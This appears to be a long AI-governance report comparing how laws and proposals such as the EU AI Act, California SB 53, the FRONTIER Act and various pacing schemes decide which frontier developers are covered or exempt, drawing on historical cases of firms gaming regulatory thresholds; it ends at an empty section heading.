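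The word "eventually" makes his claim easier to defend. Once almost any software company can afford 10^25 FLOP, the compute threshold excludes hardly anyone, and coverage depends on the financial conditions. A successful company that trained its own modest model would be covered when its AI revenue passed $500 million, even if the model was years behind the best. That could happen to a fair number of companies, but not to most of Silicon Valley, and very few of them would be start-ups in the usual sense.

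Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it is "hard to imagine a startup meeting" such a financial threshold. That is a bit too confident, because the same article calls Anthropic a startup, and investors have given some very young labs enough money to spend $1 billion in a year.

Anthropic has not offered to change the compute threshold in response to criticism of its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to what he saw as the four main criticisms, none of which was about which developers the bill covers. They concerned the override of state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm that would justify blocking one, and whether the draft had taken account of the summer's security incidents. Cimino promised new wording on state laws and was open to reconsidering the harm thresholds of 50 casualties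 or $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his reply in full.

Anthropic was under more pressure from safety advocates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would not license evaluators and would make dangerous models harder to block. Raising the compute threshold might have satisfied Sacks, but it would have given the safety advocates another reason to object.

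The table compares the six, using the framework's conditions for Anthropic's proposal.

| Law or proposal | Test for the main duties | What a smaller developer above the compute threshold escapes | What it still owes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Some paperwork | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; duties for new models since August 2025 |
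| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Safety framework, reports on internal use, civil penalties | Basic model reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Safety framework, registration | Basic model reports, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Safety framework, annual audit | Basic model reports, incident reports | Enacted |
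| FRONTIER Act, large tier | More than 10^26 operations, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over 36 months | Safety framework, annual audit, registration, reports on internal use | Basic model reports, incident reports, obedience to emergency orders | In committee; no further action by 9 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Everything | Nothing | Early private draft of a bill as of 5 November 2026 |

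### What each test misses

LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests judging a definition by whether it tracks risk, is hard to circumvent, is clear and can adapt. No single test here does well on all four criteria, which is partly why LawAI recommends combining compute thresholds with tiers and exemptions.

A compute threshold applied to each model can miss a company that does a lot of AI research without one very large training run. A developer could spend billions of dollars training dozens of models with 9 × 10^25 operations each and have no obligations under any of the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. A spending threshold alone would do this, but the two federal proposals do so only partly, because a company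 must pass a compute threshold before its spending matters.

In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) accepts compute as a workable measure for now but wants definitions that focus on capability and are updated as the technology changes. Such definitions would track risk better, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

Revenue is easy to check, at least for companies that publish accounts. But a revenue test misses laboratories funded mainly by investors, and it can include sales that have nothing to do with AI. Anthropic's framework avoids the second problem by counting only revenue derived from AI, though this makes the rule somewhat less clear. If a search engine uses AI to choose advertisements, for example, someone has to decide how much of the advertising income counts.

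Spending on AI is a better indicator than revenue of what a developer is trying to build, but it misses developers that get a capable model cheaply by starting from someone else's. Spending is also harder to verify. The FRONTIER Act counts it regardless of how a company records it in its accounts, so a regulator couldn't simply read the figure from an annual report. The bill also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so careful developers reach the threshold slightly sooner. This probably matters little at $1 billion, but those costs would be easy to exclude.

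A fixed threshold for the cost of training compute, like the one in the original New York test, exempts larger and larger training runs as chips improve. On Heim and Koessler's figures, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about twice as many two years later.

Legal status is the easiest test for a lawyer to apply, but it tends to be the least related to danger. A university can train the same model as a company, and an open-source licence makes a model easier to study but impossible to withdraw. The EU sensibly ends its open-source exemption for models that pose systemic risk. New York's original exclusion for universities had no such limit, although few universities can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

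Whether a developer is exempt depends on how a law combines its tests as well as which tests it uses. The FRONTIER Act places a developer in the large tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests, while meeting either one is enough under Anthropic's framework. The difference matters most for a well-funded laboratory with almost no customers, which could meet the spending test but not the revenue test.

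### A laboratory with billions in funding and little revenue

Safe Superintelligence is probably the closest real example. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without selling a product, and its founders had said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It had not disclosed how much compute it used to train its models, so it is unclear whether it was a frontier developer then.

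Suppose a laboratory has 100 employees and has raised $5 billion. It has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, spends $1.5 billion a year on AI development and earns $10 million a year from a few research contracts.

In the EU, a laboratory with few employees, low turnover and billions in the bank would have to meet every duty for models with systemic risk as soon as it offered such a model there. It might also count as a small or medium-sized company, in which case it could ask for simplified compliance even though it could easily afford full compliance. The EU's standard definition requires fewer than 250 employees and either annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The laboratory meets the employee and turnover limits, so its billions in the bank don't disqualify it unless a large shareholder's figures have to be added to its own.

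In California, New York and Illinois, the developer counts as a smaller frontier developer because its revenue is a fiftieth of the threshold. It has to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model on release. If it never releases the model, incident reporting is almost its only obligation. It does not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an auditor. A laboratory that plans to keep its work private until it has built something far more capable has this exemption for the whole period when outsiders would most want to know what it is doing.

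The FRONTIER Act would also put this developer in the bottom tier. Over 36 months it spends $4.5 billion, more than four times the minimum for the large tier, but earns only $30 million. If its contracts grew from $10 million to $20 million a year, its three-year revenue would reach $60 million, and it would have to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. Another $10 billion in funding would not trigger any of these duties.

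Anthropic's framework would fully cover a laboratory that has $20 million a year in revenue and spends more than $1 billion a year on research. If the laboratory cut that spending to $900 million, the framework would impose no obligations on it. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer even after the cut, because its spending over three years would total $2.7 billion.

The usual argument for a revenue condition, the cost of lawyers and auditors, doesn't apply to a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Even $10 million in compliance costs would be only 1% of that spending. Congress could therefore drop the $50 million revenue condition from the FRONTIER Act's large tier and keep the spending condition. Applying the tier to developers that meet either condition, rather than both, would be worse, because any company that had trained a model with more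 than 10^26 operations and earned $17 million a year would then need a framework and an annual audit, even if it had spent far less than $1 billion.

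## Who would be exempt under limits on AI compute

The United States briefly adopted a limit on AI computing power that exempted small buyers. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or Diffusion rule. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but not how anyone used them. Later proposals, none of which is law, would limit AI training or research directly. They differ greatly in how they treat developers trying to catch up with the leaders.

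### Small orders under the Diffusion rule

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, listed in the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, faced few restrictions. China, Russia and 21 other places could buy almost nothing. Every other country had a quota of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. The standard quota was 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

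A buyer in one of these middle countries could also import up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These imports did not count against the national quota. The White House justified the exemption by saying that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below this size, and that many came from universities, hospitals and research groups with clearly innocuous purposes.

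That argument is sensible for the typical small order, but 1,700 H100s running at their rated speed would perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, in about ten weeks. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

The exception also limited how much each buyer could import but not the number of buyers, who might have been unrelated universities or shell companies with one owner. Ten buyers who each ordered the maximum every year would have imported about 51,000 H100s by the end of 2027, slightly more than their country's whole quota.

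Large buyers could also avoid the quota, but in a different way. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company could apply for authorised status, which came with requirements on ownership, cybersecurity and staff. An authorised company's chips counted against its own allocation instead of the host country's quota. There was no such limit on the total that small buyers could import.

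Most objections were to the rule as a whole. Nvidia called it misguided and said it would harm innovation and growth, and several middle-tier countries resented their placement. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Because companies never had to comply, it is unknown whether buyers would have split their orders to stay under the limit.

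### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems. The draft's limits on training runs would apply to anyone who carries them out.

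- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers must declare the run and accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 operations, training is free of these requirements.

By Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, a training run of 10^24 operations costs about $700,000 in chip time, and one of 10^22 costs about $7,000. The exempt range therefore includes student projects and much academic work, but few commercial language models. A start-up too small to be covered by any AI law now in force could easily come under international monitoring.

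The draft also has a hardware threshold. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost very roughly half a million dollars, would have to be in a monitored facility. An unregistered cluster just below this threshold, running at its rated speed, could pass the free range's limit of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the banned range at 10^24.

These limits are far below what the leading developers already use, since 10^24 operations is a hundredth of California's threshold. One reason for setting them so low is the progress in algorithms described earlier. At the estimated pace, a run of 10^24 operations would produce what once took 10^25 after two and a half years, so a limit set at today's frontier would soon allow models well beyond it. MIRI also thinks nobody knows how much compute a catastrophic system would need, so it wants a wide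 margin. The draft would restrict research into more efficient training for the same reason.

Under this agreement, a follower could not catch up with the leaders, because it could not use more than 10^24 operations to train a model. Companies that had already trained larger models could generally keep running them. Newcomers would be worse off than under any of the other proposals here, because incumbents would keep products that nobody else was allowed to build. However, nobody would have to decide which developers were new or small, and a start-up could not avoid the limit because of its size. A separate, lower limit on further training of existing models would make it harder to improve someone else's powerful model.

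This treatment of newcomers is hard to fault if a government believes the next generation of models could kill everyone, but it would give up far more competition than necessary if the government only wants more time for safety testing.

### AI Futures Project's four options

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes four ways to pace development within the United States.

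- A temporary pause would stop improvements to frontier models. One way to enforce it is to make companies spend all their compute on inference (running existing models) for outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute would reserve perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes.
- A limit on AI research assistants would allow companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
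- A maximum level of risk, as judged by independent assessors, would apply to each company's operations.

The post describes these as rules for frontier companies but does not define a frontier company. It defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a country. Under that definition, a follower could advance freely up to the specified level and would then face the same restrictions as everyone else. But most of the options regulate how a company uses its computers, so the effect on a follower depends on whether the rule covers it before it reaches that level.

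A pause that covered every developer would stop developers behind the leaders at their current level. If the pause covered only the leaders, the others could catch up and then overtake them, unless the government extended the pause to each developer as it caught up.

A laboratory with no customers couldn't devote 70% of its compute to serving them, so minimum shares without an exemption might leave most of its chips idle. An exemption would avoid this, but it could let a much smaller developer match the leader's capabilities research. A leader with a million chips would have 5% of them, or 50,000, left for improving capabilities. AI Futures Project assumes that the leader's safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 50,000 chips would, for a total equivalent to 100,000. An exempt developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could match this by using all of them for capabilities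 research. It could also read the leader's published safety research.

If the nine-month rule applied only to frontier companies, exempt start-ups could use a frontier company's new model for AI research before the company itself could. Suppose a frontier company finishes training a model in January and starts selling access in February. Its own researchers can't use the model to develop a successor until October, but an exempt start-up could buy access and use it for AI research straight away. AI Futures Project expects the rule to lead companies to release models before using them internally, and counts this as a benefit because it gives society time to respond. But early release would also give exempt companies this advantage.

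This option may not need an exemption. A follower more than nine months behind the leaders would lose little by obeying the rule, because the leaders' nine-month-old models would be at least as good as its own newest one. The rule would begin to slow it down only as it came within nine months of the frontier. This depends on the leaders selling access to their older models and letting followers use them to build competing ones, which some AI companies' terms of service forbid.

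A maximum risk level also adjusts to the developer. A follower with weak models could advance freely as long as assessors judged its risk to be below the maximum, and would have to take more precautions as its models improved. In an example from AI Futures Project, three frontier companies may each incur a 1% risk of irreversible AI takeover per month, which it admits is enormously high. The aim is to hold the total risk to around 40%, compared with 75% at full speed. If the risks are independent, three companies reach 40% after about 17 months. A fourth company running the same monthly risk from the start would bring the total to about 50%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower everyone's limit whenever another company reached the frontier.

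None of the four options covers foreign developers. AI Futures Project accepts that domestic pacing doesn't control trailing actors in other countries, and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says US companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The limit would therefore last only as long as the US lead, unless China joined it.

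### Dean and Larsen's compute shares

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, develop the idea of limiting the share of compute a company spends on improving its models. Each company would log and classify its workloads and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, pacing reduces capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, and 51% then goes to serving customers.

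Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as any computing that makes models more capable, including experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data and training the models. A limit on this work would cover more than a limit on training runs, and a developer couldn't escape it by training many medium-sized models instead of one large one.

An appendix on how pacing could be limited to frontier companies discusses who should be covered. Coverage matters more under a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research than under a limit on absolute amounts, because a share doesn't reflect a company's size. If a law held frontier companies to 20% and left everyone else at 66%, an exempt developer with 30% of a leader's chips could do about as much capabilities research as the leader. For a while, a close competitor would be exempt because it owned fewer chips.

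Such a follower could advance as fast as its money allowed until it counted as a frontier company. It would then have to cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. If the law defined the frontier by capability, this would happen roughly when the follower caught up. If the law used revenue, as the California law does, a laboratory without customers might overtake the leaders and still be exempt.

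An exemption could also help leading developers. Computing done outside the company is one of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most. For example, a covered developer could pay an exempt one to run its experiments and keep its own reported share at 20%. A law for frontier companies would need to count research they buy as well as research they do themselves.

### Amodei's proposals

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

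Only the second step would limit development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the companies could agree on capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would need particular safety certifications before its developer could continue. The companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.

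A voluntary agreement binds only the companies that join it. A large company that refused to join would be as free as a start-up to reach the participants' level and pass it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's view that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective method, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

Amodei intends smaller developers to be treated differently from companies that refuse. In a post on X about the employees' letter, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He added that this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help challengers, including those that release open models. He also said California's law completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, but smaller frontier developers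 still have some reporting duties.

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel and strangle new companies with burdensome regulation. The second objection doesn't apply to a limit that exempts companies behind the leaders. That criticism would be fair if newcomers also had to pay for evaluators and audits, but a newcomer that is free to train while its largest competitors slow down gains an advantage.

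An exemption might give new and smaller developers too large an advantage. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any intervention to avoid both systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and concentrating power in a few companies. An exemption helps with the second aim, but it works against the first if the exempt developers are less careful than the leaders, because the leaders would lose ground to them.

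Amodei outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply to frontier companies and not to smaller ones. A regulator could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values himself.

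Under a capability threshold, the rule for followers is fairly clear if "frontier" refers to what a company can build. A follower may advance freely up to the threshold, and then it must show that its safety work has kept up, just as the leaders must. If "frontier" depends partly on revenue or spending, as in Anthropic's framework from June, a small company could pass the threshold without having to show this.

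The law would also impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to the technology newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The wait has the same loophole as the nine-month rule. If a company released its new model before the wait was over, an exempt follower could use it for AI research before the company itself could. Applying the wait to everyone who uses the model would close the loophole, but enforcing it against thousands of customers would be much harder.

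### The antitrust problem

If the leaders agreed on limits among themselves, they could be breaking US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the justification.

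Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause has this form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk under Section 1, but its competitors can carry on. A formal contract with notification, verification and penalties would be far more effective, but each of those features would be evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

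Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that falls between these extremes. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and the other participants pause work on similar models. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor instead of with its competitors. A participant behind the leaders could keep advancing until its own model failed a test or became similar to one that had. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

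The safety motive may not be much of a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe, as Felstead allows, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. A friendly federal administration couldn't remove that risk, because state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

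Exempting followers would not make such an agreement lawful either, because the participants would still have agreed to restrict their own output. The exemption would make the agreement less useful as a cartel, since the exempt companies could take the participants' customers. An agreement to press followers into joining, perhaps by refusing to sell them access to models, would probably raise another antitrust problem.

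Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions for this reason. The request has made some people more suspicious, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Holland & Knight notes that existing protections, including a law on joint research, only partly cover such agreements. The firm thinks a court would view competitors who jointly invest in safety research but set their own development schedules very differently from competitors who agree to slow down together.

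Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require frontier developers to stop when their models pass specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so this would remove most of the antitrust problem. It would also bind companies that refused to sign a voluntary agreement. But Congress would have to define "frontier developer", whereas a voluntary agreement can list its members.

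## How firms change to stay exempt

Whatever definition of a frontier developer Congress chose, companies near the boundary would have a reason to change their size, structure or products. AI laws are too new to show how often this will happen, but firms in other industries have dealt with thresholds for decades. Some stay just below the limit or act through a small company that qualifies for the exemption. Others design a product to fit under the limit or move business into the exempt range.

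### French firms with 49 employees

In the 1990s and 2000s, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size for two years running, with 12% doing so, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of those with 52.

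To estimate what the rules cost, Garicano and colleagues compared these numbers with a power law, the smooth curve that firm sizes follow in many countries. Their curve has about 3.5 times as many firms with 20 employees as with 40. The actual number of firms is above the curve just below 50 employees, well below it from 50 to 58, and somewhat below it at larger sizes. A 2.3% tax on wages, partly offset by a small fixed saving, would produce roughly this pattern. For a firm hiring its 50th worker, the total cost is about a fifth of one worker's pay, or €6,700 a year. If this estimate is right, firms will go to some trouble to avoid a fairly modest cost.

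Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, argue that many of these firms only claimed to be small. When they recounted each firm's employees from social security records, which list every employee separately, the peak at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% as the true number approached 50. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on, which brought the declared total to 49.

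Garicano and colleagues had doubted that lying explained much, because France had 2,190 inspectors and heavy penalties. They also found that the average worker's hours rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 a year just below the threshold, which suggests that some firms really were getting more work out of fewer people. But Askenazy and colleagues point out that the inspectors were looking for undeclared workers. Nobody checked the headcount on the tax return, because it generally didn't affect the tax.

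The law required works councils based on a firm's full-time equivalents, not its declared headcount. Yet the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared headcount reached 50, and didn't jump when the true number of full-time equivalents did. In practice, many firms avoided the requirement by declaring fewer employees.

The evidence that firms really stayed small is weaker than it first looked, although nobody disputes the peak in declared sizes. The original study's estimate that the rules cost France 3.4% of GDP is probably too high, because it assumes that firms did stay small. AI regulators could easily make the same mistake of treating declared size as actual size. If several developers reported training runs just under a compute threshold, a regulator would have to find out whether they had trained smaller models or counted less of the compute.

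### DISH and the very small bidders

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gives small businesses a discount when it auctions the right to use radio frequencies. In an auction that began in late 2014, a company with average revenue of $15 million or less over the previous three years could get 25% off its winning bids. Two of the biggest winners, Northstar and SNR, had almost no revenue. They won 43.5% of the licences with bids of $13.3 billion and then claimed discounts of about $3.3 billion, according to Millett's 2022 opinion for a federal appeals court in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*.

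Both companies were new, and neither had officers or directors when it applied. The telecommunications company DISH, whose revenue averaged more than $13 billion a year, owned 85% of each and paid for about 98% of their winning bids. The two companies still described DISH's stake as non-controlling.

The FCC already had rules for this. It counts the revenue of anyone who controls a bidder, legally or in practice, as part of the bidder's own. Fixed rules determine legal control, but to judge practical control the FCC looks at the whole relationship, including who runs the business each day, makes the major decisions and receives the profits. DISH was going to build and run both companies' networks. The companies needed DISH's permission to pay any employee more than $200,000 a year, and they had coordinated their bids with it.

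The agreements also gave each company one 30-day window to sell itself to DISH at a guaranteed profit. A company that declined would face billions of dollars of debt within two years, with far too little revenue to repay it. The FCC concluded that DISH controlled both companies and refused them the discounts in August 2015.

The case then took nearly seven more years. In 2017 the appeals court agreed that DISH was in control but said the companies should have had a chance to fix the problem. The companies rewrote their agreements, the FCC refused again in 2020, and the court upheld that decision in June 2022.

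The FCC could wait because the dispute was about money. If Northstar and SNR weren't small, they owed the full price or a penalty. Under a cap on AI training, if a regulator needs several years to establish that a large company controls an exempt developer, the developer will have trained its model long before then, and a fine won't undo that. The regulator would need to settle who controls the developer before a large training run begins.

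An exemption rule would also need to avoid treating every investor as a hidden owner. Millett notes that small companies often depend on large investors because buying and using radio frequencies is expensive, and that FCC staff had given discounts to some small businesses under investors' "extensive supervision". Young AI laboratories often depend on large investors for much the same reason.

### A carrier under 10,000 tons

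The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each signatory's aircraft carriers, and Japan's limit was 81,000 tons. But the treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers didn't count toward the limit. Two large converted ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, officially used about two-thirds of Japan's allowance. In the late 1920s the navy planned another carrier, *Ryujo*, at about 8,000 tons, which would have used none of the remaining allowance.

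To save weight, the designers gave *Ryujo* a light hull and a single hangar. During construction the navy doubled the number of aircraft the ship had to carry, to 48, and added a second hangar on top of the first. This made the ship top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild it soon after it entered service in 1933.

The London Naval Treaty ended the exemption for small carriers in 1930, while *Ryujo* was still under construction. It redefined an aircraft carrier to include ships of any displacement built specifically to carry aircraft. *Ryujo* therefore counted against Japan's total, and Japan built no more carriers like her.

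Negotiators had used tonnage as a rough measure of military strength, but the navy wanted aircraft, so it fitted as many as it could into a ship light enough to be exempt. An AI developer under a compute cap would have a similar reason to improve its models in ways the cap didn't measure, such as using better data or more compute when the model answers questions.

*Ryujo* also shows a limit to Kaplow's argument that an exemption can be useful because firms shrink to qualify. The argument holds if the smaller product replaces a larger one. But an exempt *Ryujo* would have added to Japan's fleet, because Japan could still have used its whole allowance on other carriers. An AI developer under a cap on total compute might likewise use its whole allowance and train exempt models as well.

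### Mergers that nobody had to report

US companies have to notify the competition authorities before large mergers, so that officials can challenge harmful ones before they happen. In 2001 Congress raised the notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million. Mergers between the two thresholds were still illegal if they harmed competition, but companies no longer had to report them in advance.

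In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used this change as an experiment, comparing newly exempt mergers with those above $50 million, which companies had to report before and after 2001. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any divergence between them after 2001 would show the effect of the exemption. The data covered 18 years and more than 57,000 mergers.

Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors in that range rose sharply, while other mergers did not. Wollmann attributes essentially all of the increase to companies responding to the lack of scrutiny. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) reports that the change consolidated more than $50 billion of US output over ten years.

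Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the exemption led to more mergers but not that they did any harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they had the same industry code, and these codes are often much broader than a real market. Some companies may also have merged simply because merging had become cheaper and less uncertain. Wollmann acknowledged that his results couldn't show which threshold would be best.

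His later research on dialysis clinics answers part of this criticism. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse. Making companies report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost $10 million and produced about $2 billion in benefits. This shows that small deals can do a lot of harm, although the 200 to 1 ratio won't apply to mergers in general, because dialysis is an unusually local business in which a small merger can remove a patient's only alternative.

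Another study of the 2001 change, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, compares industries that were more and less exposed to it. It also associates the change with a larger share of mergers within the same industry and more mergers by repeat buyers. However, it finds a shift towards larger deals, which would be unexpected if companies were mainly moving into the exempt range. The response differed greatly between manufacturing and services.

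The most worrying result for AI is the collapse in merger investigations. Congress exempted small mergers from a reporting duty, and in practice this exempted them from most enforcement as well. An AI law could have the same effect if it capped every developer's training compute but required reports only from large developers. Small developers would still be legally subject to the cap, but the regulator would be unlikely to notice if they broke it.

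### Which computing to count

A compute limit can apply to a training run, a model, a family of related models or a whole company. A developer can be exempt under one of these definitions but not another, even if the number stays the same. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, and a developer uses 6 × 10^25 for a model's main training run and 3 × 10^25 for later training. It uses another 2 × 10^25 on a second model that generates data for the first. The largest run is below the limit, and so is the finished model, at 9 × 10^25. But the whole project used 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. If the company completed three such projects in a year, it would have used 3.3 × 10^26.

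A limit on each run is the easiest to check, but the result depends on how the developer divides the work into runs. Counting by model includes later training. Counting by family could treat models that differ only by a little fine-tuning as one, which might also spare the developer from repeating the same paperwork. A company-wide total leaves the least room for reorganising work to stay exempt, but it also includes routine and harmless computing. Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit capabilities research as a share of a company's compute is meant to avoid this by sorting the work into categories, but it gives companies a reason to argue about the categories.

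California counts the total computing used for each model. Acheson and Epstein (2025) write in their law-firm guide, *California SB 53*, that this total includes the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes. A developer therefore can't stay below 10^26 operations by treating later training as a separate run. Once a model makes it a frontier developer, its duties for that model continue even if it uses less computing afterwards.

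The EU AI Act also counts training compute cumulatively, and its recitals mention compute used to generate synthetic training data. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 operations.

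The one-third rule protects the many small companies that adapt existing models, since ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute. But some enhancements need little compute, so a company could make a model considerably more capable without becoming its provider under the rule. The original provider would still have duties for its own model, but it may know nothing about the modified one. The rule is a reasonable way to decide who must file paperwork, but it would be much too generous for deciding who may exceed a cap.

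*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles that would make these counts harder to manipulate.

- Count all the computing and technical spending that goes into a project, including discarded attempts and models used to train the final one.
- Leave out the cost of free, openly available resources that others produced.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
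- Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
- Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
- Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either is enough.
- Update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly.

Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. They say that figure left out the cost of a stronger model that helped train DeepSeek-V3. A law that used the same accounting would encourage developers to move costs into whatever it left out, though Casper and colleagues don't accuse DeepSeek of avoiding a law.

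The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI companies, wants a narrower count of compute that leaves out abandoned branches of a project and repeated calculations. Heim and Koessler also advised a narrow count, covering only pre-training, but they had light duties in mind. A cap would give developers a much stronger incentive to leave compute out, so the broad count seems better there, though it requires more judgment. If basic research helps with five later models, for example, someone has to decide how much of its compute belongs to each.

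The two exclusions also need limits. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count an open model if the same developer released it recently, perhaps within the previous six months. Otherwise a company could keep its own work out of the count by releasing it openly. They don't say how to treat a developer that starts from someone else's open model that is already above the threshold. Under a cap, this would be one of the most important cases, because a small developer could start with most of the capability the cap was meant to restrict.

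The exclusion for safety work makes sense for a reporting threshold, since developers shouldn't have to do more paperwork because they tested a model carefully. But research that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. Casper and colleagues would exclude only safety work that doesn't make the model more useful, and would require developers to justify each exclusion in the itemised report. The French tax returns suggest that this requirement would achieve little if nobody checked the reports.

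### Who counts as one developer

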